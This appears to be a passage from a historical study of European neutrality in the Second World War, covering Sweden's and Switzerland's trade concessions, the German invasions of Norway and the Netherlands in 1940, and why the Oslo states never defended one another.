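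It is unclear whether Germany ever seriously considered invading Sweden. Packard says the plan for the attack on Denmark and Norway originally included Sweden. Nickels believes Hitler showed too little interest for the general staff to draw up invasion plans, although a German tank division commander in Norway sketched one in 1943. Nickels puts more weight on geography. Once Germany held Norway, an Allied landing in Scandinavia became less likely and Sweden was on the edge of the war. Germany already had transit rights and steady deliveries of ore, which were most of what it could have gained from an occupation.

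### What the neutrals gave and what they were paid

Golson's thesis covers Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. He looks at what these countries did, because their governments often did not do what their diplomats promised. He sorts their wartime trade into common categories, adjusts it for changes in price, and adds smuggled goods, services, capital transfers and labour. The price adjustments are imperfect. For example, Swedish exports shifted towards lighter, more valuable goods, so Golson thinks his figures probably understate their real volume.

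He explains the results with a simple model. Let *X* be a belligerent's net gain from invading, after subtracting the cost of the fighting. Let *Z* be the neutral's concessions and *Y* the harm an invasion would do to it. The belligerent prefers trade if *Z* is greater than *X*, and the neutral will not concede more than *Y*. With one belligerent, peace therefore requires

*X* < *Z* < *Y*.

This is close to the earlier condition, with *G* − *r* written as *X* and *t* as *Z*. Golson then adds a second belligerent. Each side now also resents what the neutral supplies to its enemy. If *A* is the value of that trade, peace requires

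*X* + *A* < *Z* < *Y*

for both sides at once.

The example below applies the model to Sweden, using invented numbers. In the Allies' case, "invasion" can stand for a blockade or other retaliation against Sweden, which was the more realistic danger.

| Situation | Side | *X* | *A* | *X* + *A* | *Z* | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Germany | 4 | 3 | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| 1941 | Allies | −6 | 8 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
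| 1944, trade unchanged | Germany | −1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| 1944, trade unchanged | Allies | −2 | 8 | 6 | 3 | No |
| 1944, exports to Germany cut | Germany | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 1944, exports to Germany cut | Allies | −2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

In 1941 Germany was strong, and Sweden had to send it a lot of goods. By 1944 Germany had few troops to spare, so an invasion would have left it worse off, while the Allies had become better able to punish Sweden. Sweden could then satisfy the Allies just by selling less to Germany, without giving them anything more.

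Sweden's real trade followed a similar course. In December 1939 Sweden promised Britain that its exports to Germany would not exceed their 1938 value. From July 1940 to September 1943 it mostly deferred to Germany, which obtained Swedish iron ore especially cheaply. Exports to Germany peaked in 1941. Swedish negotiators usually settled terms first with whichever side they thought stronger, then took the result to the other.

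Sweden also traded secretly with Britain throughout this period. Aircraft and fast ships carried ball bearings and other goods past the German blockade. In return, Sweden received petrol from the United States, since Germany could not supply nearly enough. Britain needed better bearings because failures of British-made ones had grounded many Royal Air Force planes, according to VoxEU.

The neutrals got something in return for their concessions. Sweden imported more goods from Germany than it exported there, and it needed German coal and food. The belligerents also paid the neutrals for shipping, insurance and banking. This points to a weakness in Golson's model, which puts the neutral's loss and the belligerent's gain on a single scale. By trading ball bearings for coal, Sweden might lose nothing overall while Germany gained a great deal. That would leave more room for a peaceful bargain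 than the model implies.

Some concessions were mostly promises. Switzerland said it would let thousands of its people work in Germany, but Golson estimates the number peaked at about 1,800. An earlier historian, relying on German labour statistics, had put it at 16,970. Golson thinks the promises still helped to dissuade Germany from invading.

As Germany weakened, Sweden became bolder. It ended the regular transit of German troops in August 1943. The Allies increasingly pressed Sweden to stop selling ball bearings to Germany, and in mid-1944 they threatened retribution unless it cut its trade with Germany. That August Sweden withdrew insurance from its ships sailing to German ports, and in September it closed its own Baltic ports to German ships. Germany did not respond militarily to any of these steps.

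This sequence is better evidence for Golson's view than the survival of the neutrals alone, because the concessions shrank as the threat did. But he studies only countries that stayed out, and he has no measure of *X* apart from what Germany did. He concludes that a neutral escaped because its concessions were worth more than an invasion, and that Germany invaded Norway and Belgium because no concession could have matched the strategic gain. Both conclusions are plausible, but a Swedish minister in 1940 could not have used the model to work out how much Sweden needed to concede.

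### Refugees and stolen gold

Switzerland gave refuge to tens of thousands of civilians during the war, but it also turned back more than 20,000 people at the border, many of them Jews. Before the war, according to Dreyer and Jesse, the Swiss had asked Germany to mark the passports of Jews with a "J". In August 1942, with deportations from France under way, the authorities tightened border controls. The minister responsible, Eduard von Steiger, compared Switzerland to a crowded lifeboat.

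These refusals are hard to defend as necessary for staying out of the war. Germany wanted Swiss goods, credit and railways, and there is little sign that it required the Swiss to reject refugees. A more generous policy might have annoyed Germany, but it would have done almost no harm to the German war effort. The Commission finds that Switzerland was better fed than many of its neighbours, and that nutrition was not a determining factor in refugee policy.

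The gold purchases had some connection to security because they gave Germany a reason to value an independent Switzerland, but they also helped Germany profit from robbery and murder. Most of the stolen gold came from central banks, but some had belonged to murdered Jews. In 1946 Switzerland paid the Allies 250 million francs to settle their claims over the gold, about a fifth of what the National Bank had paid Germany for it.

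News reports about the Commission contradict each other on whether Swiss help lengthened the war. Deutsche Welle's *Switzerland Faced with Unsavoury Past* (2002) says it did, while Swissinfo says Swiss exports did not. To settle the question, one would have to know how easily Germany could have found other weapons and other sources of foreign currency.

Sweden had also restricted Jewish immigration before the war, but in October 1943, when the German occupiers of Denmark began to arrest Jews, it announced that it would take them in. About 7,200 Jews and some 700 non-Jewish relatives escaped across the narrow strait to Sweden. They had somewhere to go because Sweden was still neutral. The offer was also less risky than it would have been in 1941. Sweden had stopped the troop trains less than two months earlier, and Germany had not retaliated.

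Golson declines to weigh Sweden's ball-bearing exports against the rescue of the Danish Jews, because he sees no objective way to measure either in moral terms. That is reasonable in an economic thesis, but it means his evidence cannot show that a particular concession was justified, even if the policy as a whole helped a country survive.

### Reading an invasion that did not happen

Survival is weak evidence that an army deterred an attack, because the country may well have survived without one. Suppose the Swiss army either reduced the yearly risk of invasion from 10 to 5 per cent or left it at 10. Switzerland's chance of escaping invasion for five years would be about 77 per cent in the first case and 59 per cent in the second. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of the first only to about 57 per cent after learning that no invasion came. The same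 calculation applies to the theory that trade helped prevent an invasion.

Golson cites work on bond prices by the economist Bruno Frey and his colleagues, who found that investors saw little risk of an invasion of Switzerland after June 1940. Golson takes this as a sign that Swiss concessions were working. But the prices don't show why investors felt safer. Investors may have been reassured more by the end of the fighting in France, and their confidence began to recover before the August trade agreement was signed.

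Nickels concludes that neither country deterred Hitler, who was merely distracted by bigger enemies. He may be drawing too sharp a line between distraction and deterrence. Germany had a limited number of divisions and had to choose where to send them. Swiss fortifications and Swedish ore only had to make invasion less attractive than Germany's many other options in 1940 and 1941. This could explain why fairly modest armies and concessions were enough.

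Concessions could not protect a country whose land Hitler wanted. The Soviet Union supplied Germany with grain and oil from 1940 until the night Germany attacked in June 1941, but Hitler meant to conquer its territory for German settlement. As Nickels points out, Switzerland and Sweden lay outside the area he wanted to settle.

We also cannot know whether the bargain would have survived a German victory. Hitler called Switzerland "a pimple on the face of Europe" and said it could not be allowed to continue. According to Nickels, Hitler also wanted later generations of Germans to destroy Sweden. After winning the war, he would have had troops to spare and much less need for Swiss francs or Swedish railways.

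## When location made a neutral a target: Norway and the Netherlands in 1940

Norway and the Netherlands followed much the same policy in 1939 as in 1914. They declared neutrality and traded with both sides. Norwegian shipowners again chartered their best ships to Britain, while the government agreed to continue exports to Germany up to the 1938 level. The Dutch again mobilised their army.

By 1940, Norwegian and Dutch territory had become more valuable to Britain and Germany. Aircraft based there could now attack British cities and ships, or German industry. German naval officers also thought the last war might have gone better for them with bases in Norway. Germany now had paratroops, transport aircraft and tanks, which made a quick conquest look possible.

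### Why Germany at first preferred a neutral Norway

On 2 September 1939 Germany promised to respect Norway's territory, but warned that it would not tolerate anyone else violating Norwegian neutrality. Ziemke, in *The German Decision To Invade Norway and Denmark*, argues that Germany sincerely wanted Norway to stay neutral at this stage, because Germany gained a great deal from Norway's neutrality.

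About three million tonnes of Swedish iron ore a year reached Germany through Narvik, an ice-free port in the far north of Norway with a railway to the Swedish mines. The route mattered most from December to April, when ice closed the Swedish port of Luleå. The ore ships sailed south from Narvik through the Leads, a sheltered channel between the mainland and the coastal islands. They could stay in Norwegian waters, where British warships had no right to stop them, until they were almost within reach of German air cover.

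In October 1939 Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, asked his staff to look into bases at Trondheim and Narvik. The army replied that the terrain and the long supply lines made an invasion nearly impossible. The naval staff also doubted the idea, because it thought that only submarines could make good use of a Norwegian base for years to come and that Germany would lose the safe route through the Leads. As late as 1 January 1940, two of Germany's most senior generals agreed that Norway should stay neutral unless Britain threatened its neutrality.

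Britain had the opposite view of the Leads, because ships could use them to get past its blockade. Derry (1952), in *The Campaign in Norway*, a volume of the British official history, reports that the Ministry of Economic Warfare thought Germany could not fight actively for more than a year without Swedish ore. Closing only the Narvik route would have done much less. The ministry expected it to deprive Germany of about a million tonnes over the winter and cause "acute industrial embarrassment". Derry suspects that the Allies overestimated the ore's importance, and Raeder does not seem to have regarded losing the Narvik route as a catastrophe.

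Norway's coast was valuable even without the ore. In a 1929 book, the German admiral Wolfgang Wegener pointed out that Britain had blockaded Germany in the First World War along a line from the Shetland Islands to Norway. If Germany had held the Norwegian coast, Britain would have had to fall back to a line through the Faroes and Iceland, which was much harder to patrol. The coast also mattered to the British because the airfield at Stavanger was the closest on the Continent to Scapa Flow, their main fleet base.

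### How each side came to fear the other

Within a month of the outbreak of war, Winston Churchill, again the minister responsible for the navy, began urging the Cabinet to mine the Leads. His colleagues hesitated to violate a small neutral's waters, particularly while they hoped to reduce the ore trade by negotiation.

The Soviet attack on Finland on 30 November gave the Allies a better reason to go to Scandinavia. On 5 February 1940 Allied leaders approved a plan to send at least two brigades to help the Finns. The main force would land at Narvik and advance along the railway through the Swedish mines, while five British battalions occupied Trondheim, Bergen and Stavanger. The plan allowed for up to 100,000 British and 50,000 French troops if the fighting spread to southern Sweden. Derry believes the Allies sincerely wanted to save Finland, but he is clear that they also wanted the ore.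 Norway and Sweden would not let the troops through, and Finland made peace on the night of 12 March, before the expedition could sail.

Meanwhile, on 11 December, Vidkun Quisling, the leader of a tiny Norwegian party modelled on the Nazis, told Raeder that the Norwegian government had secretly agreed to a British occupation. This was untrue, but Raeder took the danger seriously and passed the story to Hitler. On 14 December Hitler met Quisling and ordered a study of how to take Norway. Raeder still thought a neutral Norway would be best for Germany, but he wanted a plan because he did not expect its neutrality to last.

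The Germans were wrong about the Norwegian government but roughly right about the Allies. By early March, people in Stockholm were openly discussing Allied plans to take over Norwegian ports.

### The *Altmark*

In February 1940 the *Altmark*, a German supply ship, was sailing home through Norwegian waters with 299 British merchant seamen in its hold. The German warship *Graf Spee* had captured them in the South Atlantic. Norwegian naval officers boarded the *Altmark* three times on 15 February, accepted the crew's account of the voyage and did not search the hold.

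British destroyers found the ship the next day, and it took refuge in the Jøssingfjord, south of Stavanger. Norwegian torpedo boats blocked the first British attempt to board. Churchill then ordered the British captain, Philip Vian, to board unless the Norwegians would help escort the *Altmark* to Bergen under joint guard. The Norwegians refused, so that night HMS *Cossack* entered the fjord and its crew freed the prisoners after a fight that killed at least seven Germans. The Norwegian boats protested but did not fire.

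Norway had failed to satisfy either side. The British complained that it had let Germany use its waters as cover for a prison ship, and the Germans could see that Norway would not use force to keep the British out. On 21 February Hitler appointed General Nikolaus von Falkenhorst to command an invasion, and on 3 March he decided to carry it out before attacking in the west.

Derry treats the incident as the cause of Hitler's decision to go ahead. That may be too strong, since a planning staff had been at work since late January. But Hitler had hesitated until the boarding, which was much better evidence of British intentions than Quisling's stories.

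### Two plans for the same ports

Both sides went ahead in Scandinavia even though Finland's surrender had removed the Allies' main argument for entering and left Hitler without a pretext. On 13 March one of his generals noted in his diary that Hitler was still looking for one.

The British now planned to mine the Leads and keep troops ready on ships in case Germany responded. Their landing plan was called R.4, and the German plan was called Weserübung ("Weser Exercise"). Derry describes both in detail.

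| | Allied plan | German plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Narvik, Trondheim, Bergen, Stavanger | The same four, plus Oslo and Kristiansand |
| Planned force | One brigade for Narvik and five battalions for the other ports | 8,850 men carried in warships, as the first part of six divisions |
| Aircraft | None at first | About 1,200, more than half of them transports |
| Trigger | A German landing, or clear evidence that one was coming | None; the date was fixed |
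| Norwegian resistance | The Allies would not force their way in against serious resistance | The Germans would crush it |

Both plans violated Norwegian neutrality, but the German plan was more aggressive. The Allies hoped the Norwegians would accept them as protectors once Germany had reacted to the mines, while Germany was ready to conquer the country whether or not the Norwegians fought. This also gave Germany a practical advantage, since it did not have to wait for anyone else to act.

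On 28 March the Allies agreed to lay the mines on 5 April. A dispute with France over a separate plan to float mines down the Rhine delayed the operation by three days. Hitler had wanted to be ready by 20 March, but ice in the Baltic held him up. On 2 April he set the landings for 9 April.

British destroyers mined the approach to Narvik at 4.30 in the morning on 8 April. The German invasion was already under way. Its first supply ships had set out nearly a week earlier, disguised as merchant ships, and its warships had begun to leave port on the evening of 6 April. Germany later presented the invasion as a response to Allied aggression. It had good evidence that the Allies were planning something, but it was not responding to the mines.

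### The invasion and the campaign

The British had some warning. A report from Copenhagen said that a German division was on its way to Narvik in ten ships, and on 7 April British aircraft saw warships heading north. But the Admiralty told the fleet's commander that such reports were "of doubtful value". On 8 April it ordered the troops waiting in four cruisers to disembark, so that the cruisers could join the search for the German fleet. The British fleet failed to stop the landings, and Derry judged that disembarking the troops threw away the best chance of recovering the position on land.

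The Norwegian government spent much of that day protesting to Britain about the mines. Around noon a Polish submarine sank a German transport off the south coast. Fishing boats brought ashore about a hundred German soldiers, who said they were on their way to protect Bergen. The government still did not order mobilisation until the early hours of 9 April, when German ships were already in the fjords, and even then it called the men up by post.

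By the end of the day Germany held Oslo, Bergen, Trondheim, Narvik and most of the main centres where the Norwegian army would have assembled. It also occupied Denmark, mainly to make the attack on Norway easier. Denmark had signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in 1939 and Norway had refused one, but Germany attacked both countries on the same morning.

The old fortress of Oscarsborg delayed the German landing at Oslo by sinking the heavy cruiser *Blücher*, which was carrying part of the force meant to take the capital. This gave the king, the government and parliament time to escape. They rejected a German demand to accept Quisling as prime minister, and what was left of the army fought on.

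British, French and Polish troops arrived from mid-April. The British fleet was already keeping away from the southern coast because of German aircraft, and without air cover the Allied troops could not hold central Norway, which they left in the first days of May. In the far north they captured Narvik on 28 May, three days after receiving orders to evacuate because of the Allied defeats in France. The king and government sailed for Britain on 7 June, the last Allied troops left on 8 June, and the remaining Norwegian forces on the mainland surrendered on 10 June.

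Germany lost three cruisers and ten destroyers, about half its destroyers, in conquering Norway. Ziemke concludes that the conquest made no significant difference to the outcome of the war. Germany captured rich iron mines in France that summer, so it needed the Narvik route less. Both sides may have fought over Norway because they overestimated its value.

### Would a stronger Norway have been safer?

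About 13,000 Norwegians were under arms on 8 April, nearly half of them in the far north, where the government feared a Soviet attack. Golson's figure of 56,000 presumably includes men who were still at home. Conscripts were supposed to train for thirteen weeks but got eight. The coastal forts had only some of their gunners and no infantry to protect them. The navy had not laid the minefield meant to be the Oslofjord's main defence.

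Derry attributes this weakness to a century of peace, faith in the League of Nations, the Labour Party's distrust of the officer corps and a belief that the British navy would protect the coast anyway. That last belief had some basis, since the British fleet was far stronger than Germany's and Raeder had warned Hitler that the German navy could not sustain a long fight off Norway. But the Norwegians wrongly assumed that British naval superiority would stop Germany from attempting an invasion.

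Better Norwegian preparation could have seriously disrupted the German plan, which depended on surprise. German planners expected the greatest danger to come as the ships passed the harbour defences. Nearly the whole German fleet was already carrying or escorting the small first wave, so Germany could not have sent a much larger one. A single old fort sank the *Blücher*, so alert forts and a proper minefield might have defeated several of the landings. Mobilising even a few days earlier would also have kept the Germans from capturing so many army depots before Norwegian soldiers reached them.

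Even if Norway had beaten off the landings, it would not have stayed out of the war. It would still have been fighting Germany, probably alongside the Allies. A stronger Norway might have deterred Hitler from attacking at all, but he invaded despite great risks to his navy. The Allies were also about to put pressure on Norway, so to remain neutral it would have had to be ready to fight them too.

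### Why Germany no longer spared the Netherlands

In 1914 the German army went around the Netherlands, partly so that Germany could keep importing goods through Dutch ports. Hitler was planning to invade the Netherlands before the next war began.

Hitler (1939), in *Minutes of a Conference on 23 May [19]39*, explained his reasons to his senior commanders. He intended to attack Poland and hoped that Britain and France would stay out. If they did not, he expected Britain to bring the war as close to the Ruhr as it could. The Ruhr, near the Dutch border, was the centre of German heavy industry, and losing it would cripple Germany's ability to fight. He predicted that the Dutch and Belgians would eventually give in to Allied pressure, under protest. He concluded that Germany had to take the air bases in both countries, occupy the Netherlands "with lightning speed" and set up a new defensive line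 on Dutch soil.

He also wanted the Low Countries for an attack on Britain. If Germany held them and defeated France, he argued, its aircraft and submarines could cut off Britain's food supplies and force it to surrender. He said treaties and questions of right and wrong did not matter.

The minutes are only a summary by Hitler's adjutant, and the threat to the Netherlands depended on Britain joining the war. But Hitler's later orders followed the same reasoning. On 6 October 1939, with Britain now in the war, he publicly assured the Dutch of Germany's traditional friendship. Three days later he ordered the army to prepare an offensive that would seize as much Dutch, Belgian and French territory as possible, to fight Britain and protect the Ruhr.

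At the conference in May 1939 Hitler was afraid of what Britain might later make the Dutch do, and they could do little to reassure him. He did not claim that they had broken their neutrality, although Germany accused them of it when it invaded a year later. According to a British Official Wireless report issued on the day of the invasion, the Dutch had consistently refused both guarantees of support from other countries and non-aggression pacts. Their foreign minister took the same position in February 1937, when he responded to Hitler's proposal for a pact that would include them. Belgium had accepted a British and French promise of help and the Netherlands had not, but Germany, which had given assurances to both, invaded them on the same day.

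Dutch trade was probably also worth less to Germany than in 1914. Britain had learned in the first war how to control what passed through Dutch ports, and Germany could now get grain and oil from the Soviet Union by land. Hitler hoped for a quick victory, so a safe import route for a long war mattered less to him than it had to Moltke.

Even so, German planners disagreed about how much of the Netherlands to take. Under one version of the plan, Germany would have occupied only the east, as a buffer in front of the Ruhr. The air force, under Hermann Göring, pressed for more territory because Dutch airfields were useful for bombing Britain and dangerous in British hands. By May 1940 Germany aimed to conquer the whole country. Invading it would also help draw the best Allied troops north, away from the main German attack through the Ardennes.

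Martin Wight, whose study of the neutrals appears in Wight and Yost, thought instead that small powers such as the Netherlands and Belgium invited attack because their colonies were so large compared with their own strength. This explanation fits Japan's conquest of the oil-rich Dutch East Indies in 1942 much better than the German invasion, which gave Germany no control over the Dutch colonies.

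### Warnings, postponements and five days of war

The Dutch received better warnings than the Norwegians. Hans Oster, an officer in German military intelligence who opposed Hitler, repeatedly told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin when the attack was due, starting with a date in November 1939. But Hitler kept postponing the attack, usually because of the weather, and on 20 January 1940 he decided that it probably could not start before March. Norway then took priority. Oster's information was accurate each time, but each postponement made his warning look like a false alarm.

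Another sign of danger came on 9 November 1939, when German agents crossed the border at Venlo, kidnapped two British intelligence officers who had come for a meeting, and fatally wounded a Dutch officer with them. Germany later used the meeting as evidence that the Dutch had been secretly helping Britain.

By 10 May the Dutch army had been mobilised for months and was on alert. It planned to hold fortified lines in the east and south for as long as it could. It would then fall back behind flooded land to "Fortress Holland", the area around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, and wait for Allied help. Its equipment was poor because successive governments had spent little on an army they did not expect to stop a great power. It had about 140 aircraft, most of them out of date, and Germany destroyed 65 on the first day.

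The Germans got past the floods by air. Their troops landed around The Hague to capture Queen Wilhelmina and the government, but the Dutch retook the airfields and sent about 1,300 German prisoners to Britain. Further south, paratroops and soldiers in seaplanes seized the bridges leading to Rotterdam and held them until a tank division arrived on the fourth day. French troops had reached the south of the country but could not break through to Fortress Holland. The queen and her ministers left for London on 13 May.

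On 14 May the German commander at Rotterdam demanded that the city surrender and threatened to destroy it from the air. The Dutch sent the ultimatum back because it was unsigned. German bomber crews, apparently unaware that the two sides were still negotiating, attacked the city centre, killing between 800 and 900 people and destroying about 25,000 homes.

Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht too. General Henri Winkelman, the Dutch commander, was running short of ammunition and expected no help, so he ordered his army to stop fighting that evening. Only the troops in Zeeland, alongside the French, kept fighting until 17 May. About 2,300 Dutch soldiers had died.

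The Norwegians were caught unprepared but fought for two months, while the Dutch army, which was mobilised and on alert, surrendered on the fifth day. Norway's size and mountains gave its forces room to retreat, and the Allies could reach it by sea. Early mobilisation would have helped Norway more than it helped the Netherlands, where the Germans could reach every major city within days and kill large numbers of civilians from the air.

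### When a neutral becomes a target

These two invasions suggest that a belligerent is likely to attack a neutral when it values the neutral's territory more than its trade, when it fears that a rival will seize the territory first, and when it expects a quick conquest.

Fear of a rival matters because the benefits of leaving a neutral alone last only as long as everyone else does so too. The earlier condition for an invasion to pay, *G* > *r* + *t*, can include this. Let *f* be the chance that the rival takes the country if the attacker does not, and let *L* be the harm the rival could then do from it. Invasion now pays if

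*G* + *fL* > *r* + (1 − *f*)*t*.

Suppose that Germany put the value of holding Norway, *G*, at 6 and the losses from conquering it, *r*, at 3, and that a neutral Norway was worth 8 to Germany while a British-held Norway would be a loss of 10. With no risk of a British landing, the left side is 6 and the right side is 11, so Germany leaves Norway alone. If the risk is one half, the left side rises to 11 and the right side falls to 7. With these invented numbers, Germany would invade once it thought the chance of a British landing was above about 28 per cent. Norway could therefore have become a target even if its usefulness and defences had not changed.

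The formula also shows why preparations on both sides are dangerous for a neutral. When one belligerent prepares to move in, the other raises its estimate of *f*, and its own preparations can then alarm the first. The neutral can do little to break this cycle. Even if Norway denied having invited the British, it could not promise that they would stay away.

When an attacker expects a quick victory, *r* is lower and the rival has less time to intervene. German planners had once rejected an invasion of Norway as too difficult, but they became more confident when they found that they could use fast warships and aircraft to take several ports by surprise.

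The neutrals that escaped invasion fit this account fairly well. Sweden was weak enough in 1940 for a quick conquest to look possible, but Germany was already buying its ore and, after taking Norway, had little reason to fear that the Allies would occupy Sweden first. German planners expected Switzerland to give in too, but Germany gained more from Swiss railways and banks while the country was neutral, and after France fell no Allied army was close enough to seize it.

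A country may invade a neutral even when it doesn't fear that a rival will use the neutral's territory. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 because its war plan required a route through the country. In other cases that fear may be the main motive. Britain landed troops in neutral Iceland on 10 May 1940, the same day Germany attacked the Netherlands. The British were afraid that Germany would use Iceland's harbours to attack Atlantic shipping. Iceland had no army, and its government protested but did not resist.

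## Why the neutrals did not defend one another

When Germany attacked Belgium and the Netherlands on the same morning in May 1940, their armies had no joint plan. By then Norway had been fighting for a month without Swedish troops. Yet Golson's figures for the five neutrals add up to about 1.9 million men under arms, half as many as Germany had, though with only ten tanks and about 530 modern aircraft.

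During the 1930s most of these governments met regularly to discuss trade and diplomacy, but they never promised to fight for each other.

### The Oslo group and League sanctions

On 22 December 1930 Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a convention in Oslo, and Finland joined later. Halvdan Koht, Norway's foreign minister, traces it in *The Oslo Convention and After* (1938) to the fierce trade rivalry that followed the First World War. He had reason to praise the convention, but he admitted in *Le Nord* (1938) that its practical gains to each member were hard to demonstrate. A further trade arrangement, made at The Hague in 1937, ran for only a year.

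The group had no military commitments. Any duty to help its members against an attacker fell to the League of Nations, the international body founded after the First World War. Article 16 of its founding treaty, the Covenant, required League members to cut off trade with an aggressor and let League forces cross their territory. For a small country next to the aggressor, complying could draw it into a war.

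The League's sanctions failed to stop Italy from conquering Ethiopia in 1935–36. On 1 July 1936, Switzerland, Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands and three other states declared that they could not be expected to apply Article 16 while others applied the Covenant so unevenly. Morgenthau, in *The Resurrection of Neutrality in Europe*, adds Belgium to the list and treats the declaration as the start of a new neutrality policy. According to a contributor to *Le Nord* (1939), the reasoning was that, without general disarmament, a duty to impose sanctions might make League membership dangerous for small states.

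At Copenhagen on 23 and 24 July 1938, the foreign ministers of the seven Oslo governments went further and said that they did not regard sanctions as obligatory, either for themselves or for any other League member (communiqué reprinted in Andersen 1938, in *Le Nord*). This freed them from having to punish an attack on another country, but it also released other members from any duty to do the same for them. They probably thought they were giving up very little, since League sanctions had failed to stop Italy from conquering Ethiopia.

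Switzerland would not even attend the Copenhagen meeting. According to *Chronique trimestrielle* (1938), the League's Council had released it from taking part in any sanctions on 14 May, so the meeting's main question no longer concerned it. Germany and Italy told the Swiss government that they were pleased.

In May 1939 the four Nordic foreign ministers met in Stockholm to discuss Hitler's offer of non-aggression pacts. The Spectator's *Scandinavia and Herr Hitler* (1939) reported a joint refusal, but Denmark signed a pact later that month. The ministers did agree to stay outside any group of powers that might form in Europe. On 23 August King Leopold of Belgium made a last appeal for peace on behalf of all seven Oslo states. In the *Declaration made by King Leopold* (1939), he suggested that small powers had good reason to fear being drawn into a war against their will, but he did not propose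 that they resist together.

### Belgium and the Netherlands

Belgium and the Netherlands had the strongest case for a joint defence, because they shared a long border and faced the same army, but the idea started badly. Van Waesberghe (1994), in *De Belgisch-Nederlandse verhoudingen en het gevaar van een Duitse aanval*, explains that Belgium asked for two pieces of Dutch territory at the 1919 peace conference, southern Limburg and the left bank of the Schelde. When the great powers would not consider the request, Belgium asked for a military agreement to defend Limburg jointly.

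The Dutch negotiator, Van Swinderen, replied that Belgium need not worry. Dutch troops had held Limburg throughout the war, keeping the Germans out and shortening the front Belgium had to defend. The Netherlands would treat any invasion of the province as a cause for war, and it would join the League. The great powers at first supported some form of joint defence, but the Dutch kept refusing, and the talks ended in March 1920 without Belgium gaining anything.

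Belgium's military accord with France also made the Dutch suspect that the two might attack Germany through Limburg. Dutch officers were friendlier than their government and gave the Belgian military attaché confidential staff plans. But when Leopold raised defence during Queen Wilhelmina's visit in May 1935, the Dutch would not commit themselves, even unofficially. The Belgian foreign ministry predicted that the Dutch might want to co-ordinate if they ever felt threatened by the same danger as Belgium, but only "at the eleventh hour".

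The French accord cannot have been the main obstacle, because Belgium gave up its obligations to France in 1936–37 and still had no joint plan with the Netherlands. By September 1939 the two countries were neutral on the same terms. Van Waesberghe thinks they started from opposite expectations. The Dutch remembered escaping the First World War and trusted neutrality to work again, whereas the Belgians were sure that Germany would invade both countries.

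Belgian politicians spoke in public as though Belgium and the Netherlands were already allies. In December 1939 the foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, planned to tell parliament that Belgian–Dutch solidarity was a fact, according to a study in *Bijdragen en Mededelingen betreffende de Geschiedenis der Nederlanden*. Senator Paul Crockaert, a former defence minister, said that Belgium could "rely implicitly on the Dutch". But he also pointed out a gap of about forty miles between the two armies' lines, near Antwerp, which the Belgians would struggle to fill because they had no tanks to send. The Spectator's *Belgium's Weakest Point* (1939) concluded that other forces would have to fill it. In May 1940 the French had to do so, and they could not hold the area.

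The Netherlands and Belgium had separate defence plans, which left a gap between their armies. Falling back to Fortress Holland meant giving up two-thirds of the Netherlands, according to a 1939 report reprinted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Belgo-Dutch Strategy*. The retreat made sense for the Netherlands alone, but it drew the Dutch army north, away from the Belgians.

### The Nordic states and the Winter War

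On 12 October 1939 the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland and a naval base at Hanko. A few days later the kings of Sweden, Norway and Denmark met the Finnish president in Stockholm, along with their foreign ministers, to discuss how to stay neutral. Finland received sympathy but no promise of troops.

The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November, beginning the Winter War. Sweden called itself "non-belligerent" instead of neutral, which allowed it to help one side openly. It mined the Sea of Åland to keep Soviet submarines out of the Gulf of Bothnia, sent Finland weapons and money, and let about 8,000 volunteers go to fight. In February 1940 Finland asked for two divisions of the regular army, about 20,000 men. Sweden refused but offered to let more volunteers go. King Gustaf V said publicly that intervening might draw Sweden into the war between the great powers as well as a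 war with the Soviet Union.

Norway did less than Sweden to help Finland. In a broadcast reported in *Norway's Policy Defined*, Koht said that his country's whole defence system rested on neutrality and that any adventure might be fatal. Norway's army was small and could hardly have done much for Finland anyway. Norway and Sweden also refused to let the Allied expedition through, though Talvisota.fi's *Politics of the Winter War* notes that the Finns themselves doubted the promised Allied help would arrive.

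Sweden's policy was a sensible way to help Finland without joining its war. The rifles and volunteers Sweden sent made Finland harder to conquer, and the Soviet Union did not want to fight Sweden over them. Regular divisions would have helped much more, but would also have given the Soviet Union a reason to attack Sweden.

As the Winter War ended in March 1940, Finland, Sweden and Norway began discussing a defensive alliance. Sweden was more enthusiastic than Norway, where many opposed it. Koht stressed that Norway had promised only to talk, according to the press report *Defence Pact*. Opponents had a good argument, since the peace terms had moved the Soviet frontier west and an alliance would oblige Sweden and Norway to defend a border that Finland had just failed to hold. The report *Northern States*, dated 14 March, adds that some Scandinavians no longer considered Finland fully independent.

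Then the Soviet Union objected. Its treaty with Finland, signed on 12 March, barred either country from joining an alliance against the other. On 20 March the Soviet news agency published a statement. TASS's *About Concluding a "Defensive Union" Between Finland; Sweden and Norway* (1940) said that the proposed alliance would be aimed at the Soviet Union and would break the treaty, and cited as evidence a speech by C. J. Hambro, the president of the Norwegian parliament. The Swedish foreign minister, Christian Günther, answered that the pact would be purely defensive, and the Finnish foreign minister, Väinö Tanner, said that it concerned only the three countries' neutrality. A second agency report, *Northern States*, carried both replies.

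The Soviet Union was not reassured, and Finland could not risk another war so soon. Less than three weeks later Germany invaded Norway. In mid-March the German foreign ministry had said semi-officially that Germany had no reason to oppose the alliance, but Hitler had already decided to take Norway, so the statement was hardly a sign of goodwill. The alliance probably would not have saved Norway even if the three governments had signed it that month. They had designed it to protect Finland from the Soviet Union, and they had no time to plan the defence of Bergen or Oslo.

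### Churchill's broadcast and the neutrals' answers

On 20 January 1940 Winston Churchill urged all the neutrals to do their duty under the League Covenant and stand with Britain and France against aggression (*A House of Many Mansions*, Teaching American History, 1940). Instead, he said, each neutral hoped that "if he feeds the crocodile enough, the crocodile will eat him last". He predicted that the war would spread north and south, and that only united action could end it quickly.

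Churchill understood the neutrals' hesitation and acknowledged that Germany's army and air force were larger than the Allies' and closer to the neutrals. He argued that the Allies were growing stronger and had better resources and a better cause, but this offered little reassurance to a country that Germany could reach within hours.

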